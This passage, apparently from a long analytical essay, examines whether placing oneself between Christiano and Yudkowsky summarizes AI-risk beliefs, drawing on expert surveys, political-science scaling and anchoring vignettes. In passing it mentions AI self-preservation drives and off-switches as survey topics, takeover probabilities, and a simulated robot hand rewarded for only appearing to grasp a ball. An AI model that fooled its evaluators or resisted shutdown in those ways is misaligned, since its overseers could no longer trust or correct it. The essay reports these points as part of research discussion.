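The denominator, k, is the total variance, with each belief contributing 1. In the numerator, the 1 is a belief's own variance, and (k − 1)r comes from its correlation with the k − 1 others. To get the numerator, add up the beliefs. Their sum has variance k + k(k − 1)r, which is 1 for each belief plus r for each ordered pair. Dividing by k makes this variance comparable to that of a single belief.

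For four beliefs the formula gives:

| Correlation between each pair | Share of the variance that one number carries | Typical error in guessing one belief, compared with not knowing the number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 61% |
| 0.8 | 85% | 39% |

When the beliefs correlate at 0.8, one number summarizes them well, and the example of Maria and Tom has little practical importance. At 0.25, knowing someone's exact position reduces the error in guessing their timelines or their view of alignment by only a quarter. If the correlations differ from pair to pair, putting their average into the formula gives a lower limit for the first component's share, so unequal correlations don't undermine the argument.

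High correlations between beliefs help only if the two anchors differ in the same direction as everybody else. If one anchor thinks AI is near, fast-moving and easy to manage, and the other thinks it is distant, gradual and unmanageable, a position between them measures a contrast between pairs of beliefs. That contrast accounts for (1 − r) ÷ k of the variance, where r is the correlation between beliefs and k is the number of beliefs. With four beliefs and a correlation of 0.8, that is 5%.

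### Field's survey of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, is the study that comes closest to showing whether real beliefs about AI look more like 0.25 or 0.8. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, along with about 100 PhD students and 20 LinkedIn connections. Most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, under which Field ran the study. About 10% replied, which is normal for such surveys, but people who already cared about the subject may have been more willing to answer. Academics made up two thirds of the sample and safety researchers only 9%. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from seven people.

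The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. To write the statements, Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. Three statements are about what AI will be like: future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously. Three are about priorities: AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The other three are about whether AIs may deserve moral consideration, whether existing methods can produce AGI, and whether safety work wastes time.

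Field concluded that experts hold two distinct worldviews. In the "controllable tool" view, AIs will have no goals of their own, people can switch them off, and the risks are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. The two views seem like natural ends of a scale. If people who accept the tool statements tend to reject the agent statements, a single position between the two views would be a reasonable summary of a person's beliefs.

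The correlations are weaker than the word "worldview" suggests. The survey's network diagram includes only the most strongly correlated beliefs and links them only where the correlation is statistically significant and at least 0.25, so readers don't see the weak correlations. The appendix gives fuller results for two statements. Agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about correlates with most of the other answers at between 0.2 and 0.33, ignoring the sign. Agreement that AIs may deserve moral consideration barely correlates with the other beliefs. If four beliefs all correlated at 0.2 to 0.33, a single number would account for 40% to 50% of their variance, compared with 25% if they were uncorrelated.

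That may underrate the single scale. People don't answer a five-point question the same way every time, and this noise pulls measured correlations towards zero. If answers to each statement correlated at 0.6 with the same person's answers on another day, a measured correlation of 0.25 would correspond to about 0.42 between the underlying beliefs, and one number would carry 56% of the variance. The 0.6 is illustrative, because Field didn't publish such a figure. Respondents did rate the statements again after reading a short text, which was a warning about AI, a warning about another technology or, as a baseline, a news article about AI. Their answers barely changed, which Field takes as a sign of stable worldviews.

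The survey percentages also show people mixing the two views. Before the reading, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, which counts as a tool belief, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, which counts as an agent belief. Those figures add up to 120%, so if nearly everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both. That isn't necessarily a contradiction, because someone can think public discussion overstates a risk and still want the people who build the technology to take it seriously. But it's unclear where such a person belongs on a scale from "tool" to "agent".

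Professional groups also differ far more on some statements than on others. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave the off-switch statement an average of 1.3, compared with 2.9 among academics and 2.7 in industry. The groups nearly agreed on whether drives towards self-preservation will emerge, with averages of 3.7, 3.4 and 3.4, although this is one of the two statements that define the agent view. People in industry were the most likely to reject the claim that safety work wastes time.

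Field's statements don't match the four beliefs well either. None is about takeoff speed. The only one about timelines adds "to be worth worrying about", so a person who expects AGI in 60 years and worries about it anyway has to disagree, just like someone who expects it in three. The survey's "timelines" variable, which has one of the strongest correlations with views on the seriousness of the risk, records when people think AGI should be built, not when they expect it. That is a policy preference, which would be expected to go with how dangerous people think AGI is. Two other statements, that risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned, come close to stating the overall conclusion, so responses to them reveal little about whether the separate beliefs behind it go together.

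### Other evidence on which beliefs go together

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* has newer figures that compare forecasts of timelines and risk. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field, gave the year by which they thought AGI was 50% likely and the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median year was 2033 and the median probability was 25%. People with earlier dates tended to give higher probabilities, but the correlation was only −0.25.

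A correlation of that size is almost useless for guessing one person's risk estimate from their AGI date. Its square is about 0.06, so the dates account for about 6% of the variance in the risk estimates. Someone who guessed the average risk for everyone would typically be off by 24 percentage points, and knowing each person's AGI date would reduce that only to 23. With only 59 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.

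The choice of respondents may have weakened the correlation. One commenter on the survey pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety. All 59 dates fell between 2027 and 2045, whereas AI researchers in general give a much wider range. Correlations tend to shrink when a sample leaves out one end of the range, just as height only weakly predicts success among professional basketball players. Another commenter thought the invited group represented only about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and a third named several schools of thought outside the cluster the group came from, including MIRI's and the movement for a pause. So 0.25 may be too low for everyone with an opinion about AI. It is better evidence about insiders, who are most likely to use Christiano and Yudkowsky as reference points.

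In the same survey, timelines were more informative about what people wanted to fund. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. A commenter noted that the question was ambiguous, because some people may have divided a fixed budget while others voted for everything to grow. Still, asking people when they expect AGI might be a better way to learn what they would fund than asking where they fall between two people.

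One belief can also depend on another without the reverse being true, which a correlation doesn't show. Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, analysed interviews with 97 AI researchers from the same project that supplied Field's transcripts. Expecting AGI to happen at all seemed to be roughly a prerequisite for worrying about its risks, and researchers who expected it sooner were more interested in doing alignment research. We can therefore be fairly sure that someone who worries about AGI expects it to happen, but someone who expects it may or may not be worried. Someone could be at the calm end of a scale because they think AGI will never come, or because they expect it and think it will be fine. Gates describes the analysis as messy and didn't correct for the large number of comparisons, so the pattern is only suggestive. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*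 (2025), a paper on a monthly survey of AI experts, cites a similar finding in a footnote, where O'Donovan and colleagues found that experts' views on AI safety and governance varied with how inevitable they considered human-level machine intelligence.

A single dimension describes the general public's views better. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) applied latent class analysis to nine questions about AI risk from a Pew survey of 5,255 US adults. This method groups people whose whole pattern of answers is similar, unlike a table of correlations, which relates statements to each other. It produced four groups: Concerned Pragmatists (43% of respondents), Extreme Alarm (29%), Moderate Skeptics (about 18%) and AI Ambivalent (about 11%).

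Rafe and colleagues then compared the groups' answers on road safety. The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious it considered local driving hazards such as speeding and drunk driving. A single scale of concern put the groups in the right order on most questions, but not on whether AI drives better or worse than people. Answers to that question followed trust in AI rather than the level of concern. Trust seems to be a second dimension, at least partly separate from concern.

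Someone who worries about both AI and speeding may simply be prone to worry. Rafe and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that people's general worldviews shape how they see many different risks. Answers may also agree partly because some people choose high numbers whatever the question. In either case, a single score would predict many answers well, but it would partly measure temperament or a habit of answering rather than a view about AI. The survey covered the public and didn't ask about takeoff speed or alignment, so one dimension may not fit the views of people who argue about those topics as well as it fit the survey answers.

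### What left and right can summarize

Political scientists have a much longer record of testing whether one position can stand for many opinions. When people describe themselves as left or right, or in the United States as liberal or conservative, listeners infer what they think about taxes, schools and foreign policy. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, called the link between such opinions "constraint". Static constraint is how well someone could predict a person's other attitudes from knowing one of them. Listeners make the same kind of prediction when they hear that somebody is "closer to Christiano".

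Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a sample of the electorate. Both groups gave their opinions on four domestic issues (jobs, aid to education, federal housing and fair employment) and three foreign ones. Their answers had the following average correlations:

| | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
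| Between domestic and foreign issues | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between issues and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The formula implies that one number captures about 65% of the variance in the candidates' answers on four domestic issues, and 42% in the public's. These figures are rough and probably too high, because the coefficients are for ranked answers and tend to be higher than ordinary correlations. The contrast is still clear. Converse remarked that the candidates' answers would suit factor analysis, which reduces many variables to a few dimensions, but that textbooks advise against using it on answers like the public's. Even connections that politicians took for granted could run the other way among the public. Candidates who favoured federal aid to education also tended to favour involvement abroad, but assuming the same of voters would have given worse predictions than assuming no connection.

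The summit attendees think about AI for a living, but their timelines and risk estimates were about as weakly linked as the domestic and foreign policy views of Converse's candidates. One would expect a closer link, because people who place themselves between Christiano and Yudkowsky have at least heard of both men and are presumably more like the candidates than the voters. Converse interpreted the weaker link between domestic and foreign policy as a boundary between fairly independent belief systems. A similar boundary may separate timelines from risk, although the narrow range of dates at the summit makes it hard to be sure.

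Holding one such opinion seldom logically requires holding the others. Converse gives the example of the Shakers, a religious community that practised celibacy, dressed plainly and withdrew from the secular world. They prized machinery and invented a prototype of the washing machine, although visitors who knew the Amish expected them to dislike it. Converse argued that a few thinkers combine ideas, and most people receive the combination as a package and come to see it as natural.

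If this is right, a position near Yudkowsky could be quite informative about someone who learned about AI danger from his writings, because that person probably absorbed his views on takeoff and alignment together. It would be less informative about someone who reached a similar level of worry independently. Agreement across several beliefs may also count for less than it seems to, because ten people who adopted the same four opinions from one author don't provide ten independent checks on those opinions.

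Later data suggest that labels can become more informative without people's opinions becoming much more coherent. In *Partisans without constraint*, Baldassarri and Gelman (2007) used US election surveys from 1972 to 2004 to measure how people's opinions on different issues correlated with each other and with their party or ideology. Correlations between issues rose by about 0.02 per decade, while correlations with party and ideology rose more than twice as fast. Baldassarri and Gelman concluded that the parties had moved apart, which made it easier for voters to pick the one that suited them, while voters' opinions stayed loosely connected.

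If two opinions are correlated only because each is correlated with party, the correlation between them is the product of those two correlations. If both rise from 0.2 to 0.3, the correlation between the opinions rises only from 0.04 to 0.09. Similarly, if Christiano's and Yudkowsky's public positions moved further apart, more people might know which of the two they were closer to, and each belief might better predict which one they named. A listener still couldn't infer someone's timelines from their view of alignment with much confidence.

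Even when two beliefs are strongly correlated, someone who changes one may not change the other. Coppock and Green (2022) ran survey experiments with members of the public and with political elites, and found that changing one attitude need not change related ones, even among people whose opinions fit together well. Another of the experiments suggested that elites are more likely to be scolded for inconsistency, which may be why they keep their opinions in line. So a person whose views were close to Yudkowsky's and who now expects AI ten years later than before may be no more hopeful about alignment. Christiano avoided this problem in the mathematics bet by writing down beforehand how much a loss would change both his timelines and his view of takeoff.

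## How respondents see the people at the ends of the scale

Real respondents have to guess what Christiano and Yudkowsky believe, so two people with the same belief may answer differently because they picture the two men's views differently. This is a case of differential item functioning, in which answers differ because people read the question or the scale differently, even though their beliefs are the same. *An extended hierarchical ordered probit model robust to heteroskedastic vignette perceptions* illustrates it with eyesight. If two people have different ideas of what counts as good vision, the difference between their ratings of their own eyesight won't match the actual difference in how well they see.

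For a scale between two people, let x be the respondent's probability of catastrophe, and let L and U be the probabilities that the respondent attributes to the lower and upper anchors. Someone who answers in proportion reports the position

s = (x − L) ÷ (U − L)

This is the projection formula with only one belief in it. Suppose a respondent's own figure is 40%, and they think Yudkowsky's is 95%.

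If they think Christiano's is 20%: s = (40 − 20) ÷ (95 − 20) ≈ 0.27

If they think Christiano's is 46%: s = (40 − 46) ÷ (95 − 46) ≈ −0.12

The same belief about AI can put a respondent either a quarter of the way from Christiano to Yudkowsky or off the end of the scale, calmer than Christiano.

Christiano gave both of those figures in 2023, for different outcomes. One commenter on the post, whose own figure was 80–90%, had thought Christiano's probability of an irreversibly bad future was closer to 20% than to 50%, but it was 46%. The mistake was understandable, since Alexander's list from the same year also put Christiano at 10–20%.

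It would hardly have changed that person's own answer, since at 85% they would be at 0.87 with Christiano at 20%, and at 0.80 with Christiano at 46%. A small increase in L lowers s by (1 − s) ÷ (U − L) times that increase, so mistakes about Christiano's position matter most to people who are close to him on the scale.

A listener has to convert the answer back with x = L + s(U − L), using their own idea of the anchors. If the respondent says 0.27 while placing Christiano at 20%, and the listener places him at 46%, the listener gets 46 + 0.27 × (95 − 46), or about 59%, instead of the 40% the respondent meant.

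The upper anchor is uncertain too. In a 2022 discussion, people attributed probabilities from about 95% to 99.99% to Yudkowsky. This range barely affects the calculation above because its ends are close together as percentages, though they are far apart as odds. A respondent who averages percentages would put the midpoint between 20% and 99.99% at 60%. A respondent who thinks in odds would be comparing 1 to 4 with 9,999 to 1, and the point that is the same multiple away from each is about 50 to 1, or 98%. The question doesn't specify which midpoint to use.

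### Liking, distance and the attraction of the middle

People misjudge others' opinions in a pattern that depends on their own. *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Reactions to Communication and Attitude Change* (Hovland, Harvey and Sherif, 1957) showed this with an experiment in Oklahoma, where selling alcohol was still illegal. Participants heard a speech that mildly favoured allowing it. Those whose own opinion was close to the speaker's thought it was even closer than it was, which psychologists call assimilation. Firm supporters of the ban thought the speech more favourable to alcohol than it was, and firm opponents of the ban thought it less favourable than it was, which psychologists call contrast.

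Assimilation would make people look more like the anchor they already resemble. If the respondent at 40% believed Christiano was at 35%, their position on the scale would fall from 0.27 to 0.08. The commenter at 80–90% placed Christiano too far from their own view, as contrast predicts. But this is one case, and Christiano's lower figures for narrower outcomes explain the error at least as well.

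*Using Bayesian Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling to Study Citizens’ Ideological Preferences and Perceptions* (Hare, Armstrong and colleagues, 2014) analyses a 2012 election survey in which American voters placed themselves, politicians and parties on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Liberals tended to place everyone too far to the right, and conservatives too far to the left. A far-left activist and a far-right activist may agree that Obama is to the left of Romney, but the first may see Obama as a moderate and the second as extremely liberal. Because "moderate" also sounds like "sensible", people like to apply it to themselves and their favourites, and to place opponents nearer the ends. As a result, raw self-placements understate how polarized American voters are.

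Respondents may also be drawn to the middle of a scale about AI. Hinton put himself between two positions he called extreme, and the self-described AI realist ended up in the middle too. If the middle attracts other respondents in the same way, a scale between two famous people will show more moderates than there are.

### What a name does to an answer

A name can also change what people believe. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave students articles on topics such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students read that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written the submarine article, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Students were more likely to move towards an article's conclusion if they trusted its source. Four weeks later, most of that difference had disappeared.

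People can judge a policy more by which politician or party supports it than by its content. In Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003), liberal and conservative students judged a generous or a strict welfare programme. When they weren't told which party supported it, they preferred the one that fitted their ideology. When they were told, they mostly followed their party, and they denied that this had influenced them. Barber and Pope's *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019) tested the effect of Donald Trump's support, because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on many issues. Strong Republicans became more likely to support a policy when they heard that Trump did, even if the policy was liberal.

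These results probably carry over only in part to questions about AI. Voters may have identified with a party for decades, whereas most people have never heard of Christiano and can only guess what his name stands for. People who follow the argument about AI closely are more likely to have loyalties, and they are also the only ones who can answer the question properly. The two names may pull different people in opposite directions, which could change many individual answers while leaving the average about the same. A survey could test this by giving half of the respondents the names and the other half unsigned summaries of the same two views.

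### The dispute about deferring to Yudkowsky

Some people in AI safety worry that Yudkowsky's reputation has too much influence. In his 2022 essay "Death with Dignity", he wrote that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022) replied in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel later pointed out that "Death with Dignity" had caused a strong reaction without containing any substantial new argument, which suggests that people were responding to who had written it.

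*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* lists several of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, at about 20, he expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would probably build an AI that surpassed humans around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement finding some deep insights and writing an AI that could reprogram itself, with little computing power. Progress since then has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel calls these examples cherry-picked. He later conceded that the post did little to show how to weigh them against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights.

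One critic answered that people who break new ground always have mixed records, and that many people with clean records never made a big claim. The critic also thought Yudkowsky was overconfident, but recommended correcting for that and still giving his general outlook a lot of weight. The critic added that few grant decisions would change even if his probabilities were twice as high as they should be. Another participant disagreed, arguing that if the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, work to prevent an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one world in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, the work matters in half of them, so it is 5,000 times as valuable. I find this example convincing for anyone choosing between causes, but less so for someone who has already decided to work on AI.

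The critic also noted that some people report the probability their own reasoning leads to, while others first adjust it towards what their colleagues think. If Yudkowsky reports the unadjusted number and Christiano the adjusted one, part of the distance between them reflects how much each adjusts for other people's opinions.

Deference also changes what a respondent's position means. Suppose someone would have said 20%, like Christiano, but gives Yudkowsky's 95% a weight of 30%. Their new figure is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 95, or 42.5%. The two men are 75 points apart, so the respondent's position is (42.5 − 20) ÷ 75 = 0.3, which is the weight they gave Yudkowsky. Someone else could reach 42.5% by studying the arguments and report the same 0.3.

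### Anchors that change their minds

Yudkowsky recalls that his own probability of doom was around 50% in the early 2010s, and by 2022 it was close to 100%. That breaks comparisons over time. Consider a respondent who has always thought 40%, with Christiano fixed at 20% for simplicity:

Early 2010s: s = (40 − 20) ÷ (50 − 20) ≈ 0.67

2022: s = (40 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) = 0.25

This person seems to have moved from Yudkowsky's side to Christiano's without changing their mind about anything. The person who gives Yudkowsky a weight of 30% reports 0.3 both times, even though their own probability rises from 29% to 44% as Yudkowsky's rises.

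Researchers who study quality of life detect such shifts using short descriptions of fictional people. In *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, respondents rate the same descriptions on two occasions. If the average ratings change significantly, the researchers conclude that the respondents' frame of reference has changed. This works because the wording of the descriptions doesn't change. If respondents rate Yudkowsky higher than they did ten years ago, either he or their standards may have changed. Adding a date, as in "Yudkowsky in 2022", would hold the anchor constant, but only for respondents who remember what he thought then.

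### Placing several figures

Political scientists can correct for different uses of a scale if respondents place several public figures as well as themselves. Aldrich and McKelvey (1977), in *A Method of Scaling*, developed the technique for surveys from the 1968 and 1972 US presidential elections. In the version that Hare and colleagues use, a respondent's placement z of a figure whose true position is ζ is

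z = α + βζ + u

The shift α moves all of that respondent's placements up or down, the stretch β spreads them out or squeezes them together, and u is random error. A negative β means the respondent has the scale backwards. Once α and β are known, the respondent's own position is their self-placement minus α, divided by β.

Suppose the true positions of LeCun, Christiano and Yudkowsky are −1, 0 and 1, in made-up units, and two respondents each place the three men and themselves on a scale of worry from 0 to 10.

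| | LeCun | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Self | α | β | Corrected position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | (5 − 5) ÷ 3 = 0 |
| Ben | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 2 | (5 − 7) ÷ 2 = −1 |

Both gave themselves a 5, but Ann agrees with Christiano and Ben agrees with LeCun.

In practice nobody knows the true positions, so the method has to estimate them as well. Aldrich and McKelvey looked for the list of positions Y that comes closest to everyone's placements after each respondent's placements have had their own best shift and stretch. For respondent i, let Pᵢ be the matrix that turns Y into the nearest list obtainable in this way. With n respondents, and with Y scaled so that its entries add up to 0 and their squares to 1, the total squared misfit is

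Σ|Y − PᵢY|² = n − Yᵀ(ΣPᵢ)Y

The best Y is therefore the one that makes the last term largest. It is an eigenvector of ΣPᵢ, a list that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. The eigenvector with the largest stretch, n, is useless because it puts all the figures in the same place, so the method uses the one with the next largest stretch.

*Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling* (2022), a guide to the method, points out that the technique needs at least three figures. With only two, a shift and a stretch can make any two different placements fit perfectly, so there is no misfit to minimize. The usual Christiano–Yudkowsky question provides no placements of either man, because it fixes them at the ends of the scale. To use the technique, a survey would have to ask respondents to place both men and at least one other person on a separate scale.

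The method assumes that everyone sees the figures in the same places, apart from random error. Aldrich and McKelvey themselves doubted parts of this assumption, since some respondents probably make larger errors than others, some figures are harder to place, and a changed view of one figure may affect how a respondent sees another. The guide reports that in simulations the method still recovers the figures' positions fairly well when respondents distort those positions according to whom they like. It is worse than newer methods at recovering the respondents' own positions, which a listener wants to know here.

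### Fictional people as anchors

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) replaced public figures with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of hypothetical people. Respondents rate these people on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in the ratings show how differently people use the scale.

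A survey on AI could describe three people with increasing levels of concern, and ask respondents to rate how worried each person is, and how worried they are themselves, from 1 to 5. Suppose Nina rates the three people 1, 2 and 4, Omar rates them 3, 4 and 5, and both rate themselves 3. Nina is more worried than the second person and less worried than the third, while Omar is only as worried as the first. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* converts such answers to a seven-point scale, where 1 means less worried than the first person, 2 means as worried as the first, 3 means between the first and second, and so on up to 7, which means more worried than the third. Nina gets a 5 and Omar a 2. Respondents who give two of the people the same rating, or put them in the wrong order, are harder to score.

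*Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* explains two assumptions that vignettes depend on. Vignette equivalence means that all respondents understand a description as showing the same level of what is being measured. Response consistency means that they judge themselves by the standards they apply to the people described. Both could easily fail in questions about AI. "Expects AGI within ten years" means different things to people who define AGI differently, and someone might call a fictional person with a 20% probability of doom an alarmist while considering their own 20% moderate.

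The two assumptions behind anchoring vignettes have failed in health surveys. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested descriptions of mobility and cognition on people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. Neither assumption held between countries. Vignette equivalence held within some countries, mainly in Africa, and failed within others, mainly in Asia.

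Jessee (2020), in *Estimating Individuals' Political Perceptions While Adjusting for Differential Item Functioning*, combined vignettes with Aldrich and McKelvey's method to avoid assuming that all respondents see each politician in the same place. The paper found that most of the variation in how Americans rated politicians' ideology came from real differences in perception rather than different uses of the scale. Democrats and Republicans agreed about where Republican politicians stood but disagreed strongly about Democratic ones. Such disagreements are a bigger problem when the ends of the scale are people, because someone who is wrong about Yudkowsky is also wrong about where the scale ends, whereas a voter who is wrong about Obama can still use a scale from "liberal" to "conservative".

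### Anchors made of descriptions

Employers have long used descriptions to mark the points of a scale. For *Retranslation of Expectations* (1963), Smith and Kendall had head nurses write examples of good, average and poor nursing. Other nurses then sorted the examples back into the qualities they were meant to illustrate. Smith and Kendall dropped examples that the nurses sorted inconsistently or rated very differently, and used the rest to mark points on what is called a behaviourally anchored rating scale. In a 1975 review of later studies, Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis found little evidence that such scales gave more reliable or less lenient ratings than simpler ones. Clear descriptions apparently don't guarantee better judgements, but the sorting test is an easy way to find unclear descriptions.

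The best-known scale of this kind for AI covers only alignment difficulty. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) expands an informal scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which compared the problem to projects ranging from building a steam engine to solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Each level corresponds to a technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world's strategic situation.

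| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody gives the AI a clearly bad goal |
| 2 | Careful training on human feedback |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, which adds feedback from an AI |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: ways to supervise AI on problems that people can't judge unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI researchers help to improve |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects the AI's internal workings |
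| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance, because such experiments are useless or unsafe |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because the problem is impossible |

Respondents don't need to know famous people's views, and the levels stay the same when those views change. Respondents can also spread their probability over several levels. Stephen McAleese, who reviewed the post for LessWrong, preferred this to a single p(doom) because it makes people consider concrete possibilities. Someone who chooses a low level may still worry about AI. Martin notes that misuse becomes a relatively bigger problem if alignment is easy.

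The levels only give an order, and the steps between them are uneven, so averages are misleading. Martin suspects big jumps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8. Someone who gives levels 2 and 9 a probability of 50% each has an average of 5.5, even though they give no probability to any level in between. It is safer to ask how likely the techniques up to a certain level are to be enough.

The order of the levels is also disputed. The alignment researcher John Wentworth would reverse the first three, because training on human feedback rewards an AI for fooling people. In one well-known case, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. On this view, prompting a model would still be safe in some worlds where training on feedback is not. Martin replied that this is true if deception arises by default, but that in easy worlds feedback makes models more reliable. Wentworth would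 also move the experiments from level 7 to level 4, because safe tests of dangerous systems would make much of the oversight unnecessary. Neither change moves a technique across the boundaries after levels 3 and 7, so a survey could avoid this part of the dispute by asking only about those two points.

Another objection, which is harder to avoid, is that two people can read the same table and place the same story at very different levels. Mateusz Bagiński described a future in which alignment seems to work until about 2100, when AIs far more capable than humans gradually turn out to have slightly different goals and nobody can undo it. Bagiński would put this at level 8 or higher, but Martin put it at level 2, because the AIs never deceive anyone and there is plenty of warning. Smith and Kendall's sorting test would have exposed this kind of disagreement.

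Joseph Bloom questioned whether the scale describes anything real, since most of its levels concern AI that nobody has observed. He compared it to ranking diseases by how hard they are to cure, which wouldn't help biologists much if they didn't understand the diseases. Martin accepted that the scale is mainly for orientation, but said the disease ranking would still make a useful poster in a military triage tent.

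The scale also merges two questions. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a follow-up to Martin's post, distinguishes between how demanding the tasks are that an aligned AI must perform to make the world safe, and how complex the feedback must be to make it perform them as intended. McAleese had suggested plotting these on two axes. The follow-up uses a single axis, on the grounds that people who think the tasks are very demanding usually also think the feedback must be very complex. It says the correlation isn't exact but gives no figure for it. Someone who thinks modest tasks would be enough, but that even those need complex feedback, has the same trouble choosing a level as Maria and Tom had finding a place between two people.

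## The single probability of doom and the short questions proposed instead

Someone who gives a 40% chance of human extinction by 2100 tells every listener the same thing, whatever each listener believes about Christiano or Yudkowsky. Because probabilities have a common unit, unlike positions between two people, listeners can compare two answers, average a hundred of them, or check whether somebody has changed their mind since last year. Percentages are also clearer than words like "probably" or "very unlikely", which people use to mean different things. For that reason, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends giving a range of percentages instead, even though the post mostly criticizes the use of p(doom).

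Most people who give a probability of doom don't specify an outcome and a date, such as "human extinction by 2100". The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, and the term spread widely in 2023, when prominent researchers began to warn about AI. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists some of its meanings. It can be the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200, or the chance that everyone dies shortly after AGI or superintelligence arrives, assuming that it does. Two people who use different versions may be arguing about whether language models can lead to AGI, or about how hard alignment is, without noticing that these are separate questions.

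A commenter on King's post gives an example. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that humanity will probably lose power for good. Bob thinks "doom" means that AIs kill everyone, so he says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. He actually considers a permanent loss of power 95% likely, but accepts it for the sake of progress. Alice leaves thinking that he considers it unlikely, although they nearly agree on how likely it is and disagree about whether it would be acceptable.

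### Which of Christiano's numbers people quote

In April 2023 Christiano tried to prevent such confusion by publishing a set of estimates. He gave 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, 46% for an irreversibly messed-up future, and 22% for an AI takeover. The 22% consists of 15% for a takeover by AI systems that people build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build. Of the 20% for mass death, 11 percentage points come from takeovers and 9 from other causes. So by his estimates, most people survive at least the first ten years in about half of takeovers. If every takeover counts as an irreversibly messed-up future, 24 of the 46 points involve no takeover.

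He asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might answer the same question with 33% one day and 66% the next. He also advised them not to defer even to his 15% estimate, the only one related to his day job.

Others who quote such estimates have usually kept one number and dropped the rest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives Paul Christiano's as 46%, in a list that follows a sentence about extinction risk. But he put the chance of most humans dying at 20%, and extinction would be less likely still. The list places him far above Bengio, who is at 20%, but the two would be level if it used Christiano's figure for mass death. It also gives 50% for Holden Karnofsky, the former head of the funder Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had only said that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of a takeover below 10% or above 90%, so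 the 50% may be the midpoint of that range. Grey and Segerie warn that definitions of doom vary and that many experts give no time frame, but they don't say which entries need adjusting.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, explained Christiano's entry in an older version of its *List of p(doom) values* with a note that cumulative risks "go to 50%" at human-level AI. An AI Impacts page records his 2019 estimate that failures to align AI make the future 10% worse in expectation. The same page lists the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120. The page describes what each number measures, so readers can tell that the two 10% figures are different quantities.

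Hinton's numbers vary for another reason. Grey and Segerie list him at 10–20%, while *In partial defence of p(doom)* cites him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone above 50%. His own impression is above 50%, but he lowers it to 10–20% to allow for what other people think.

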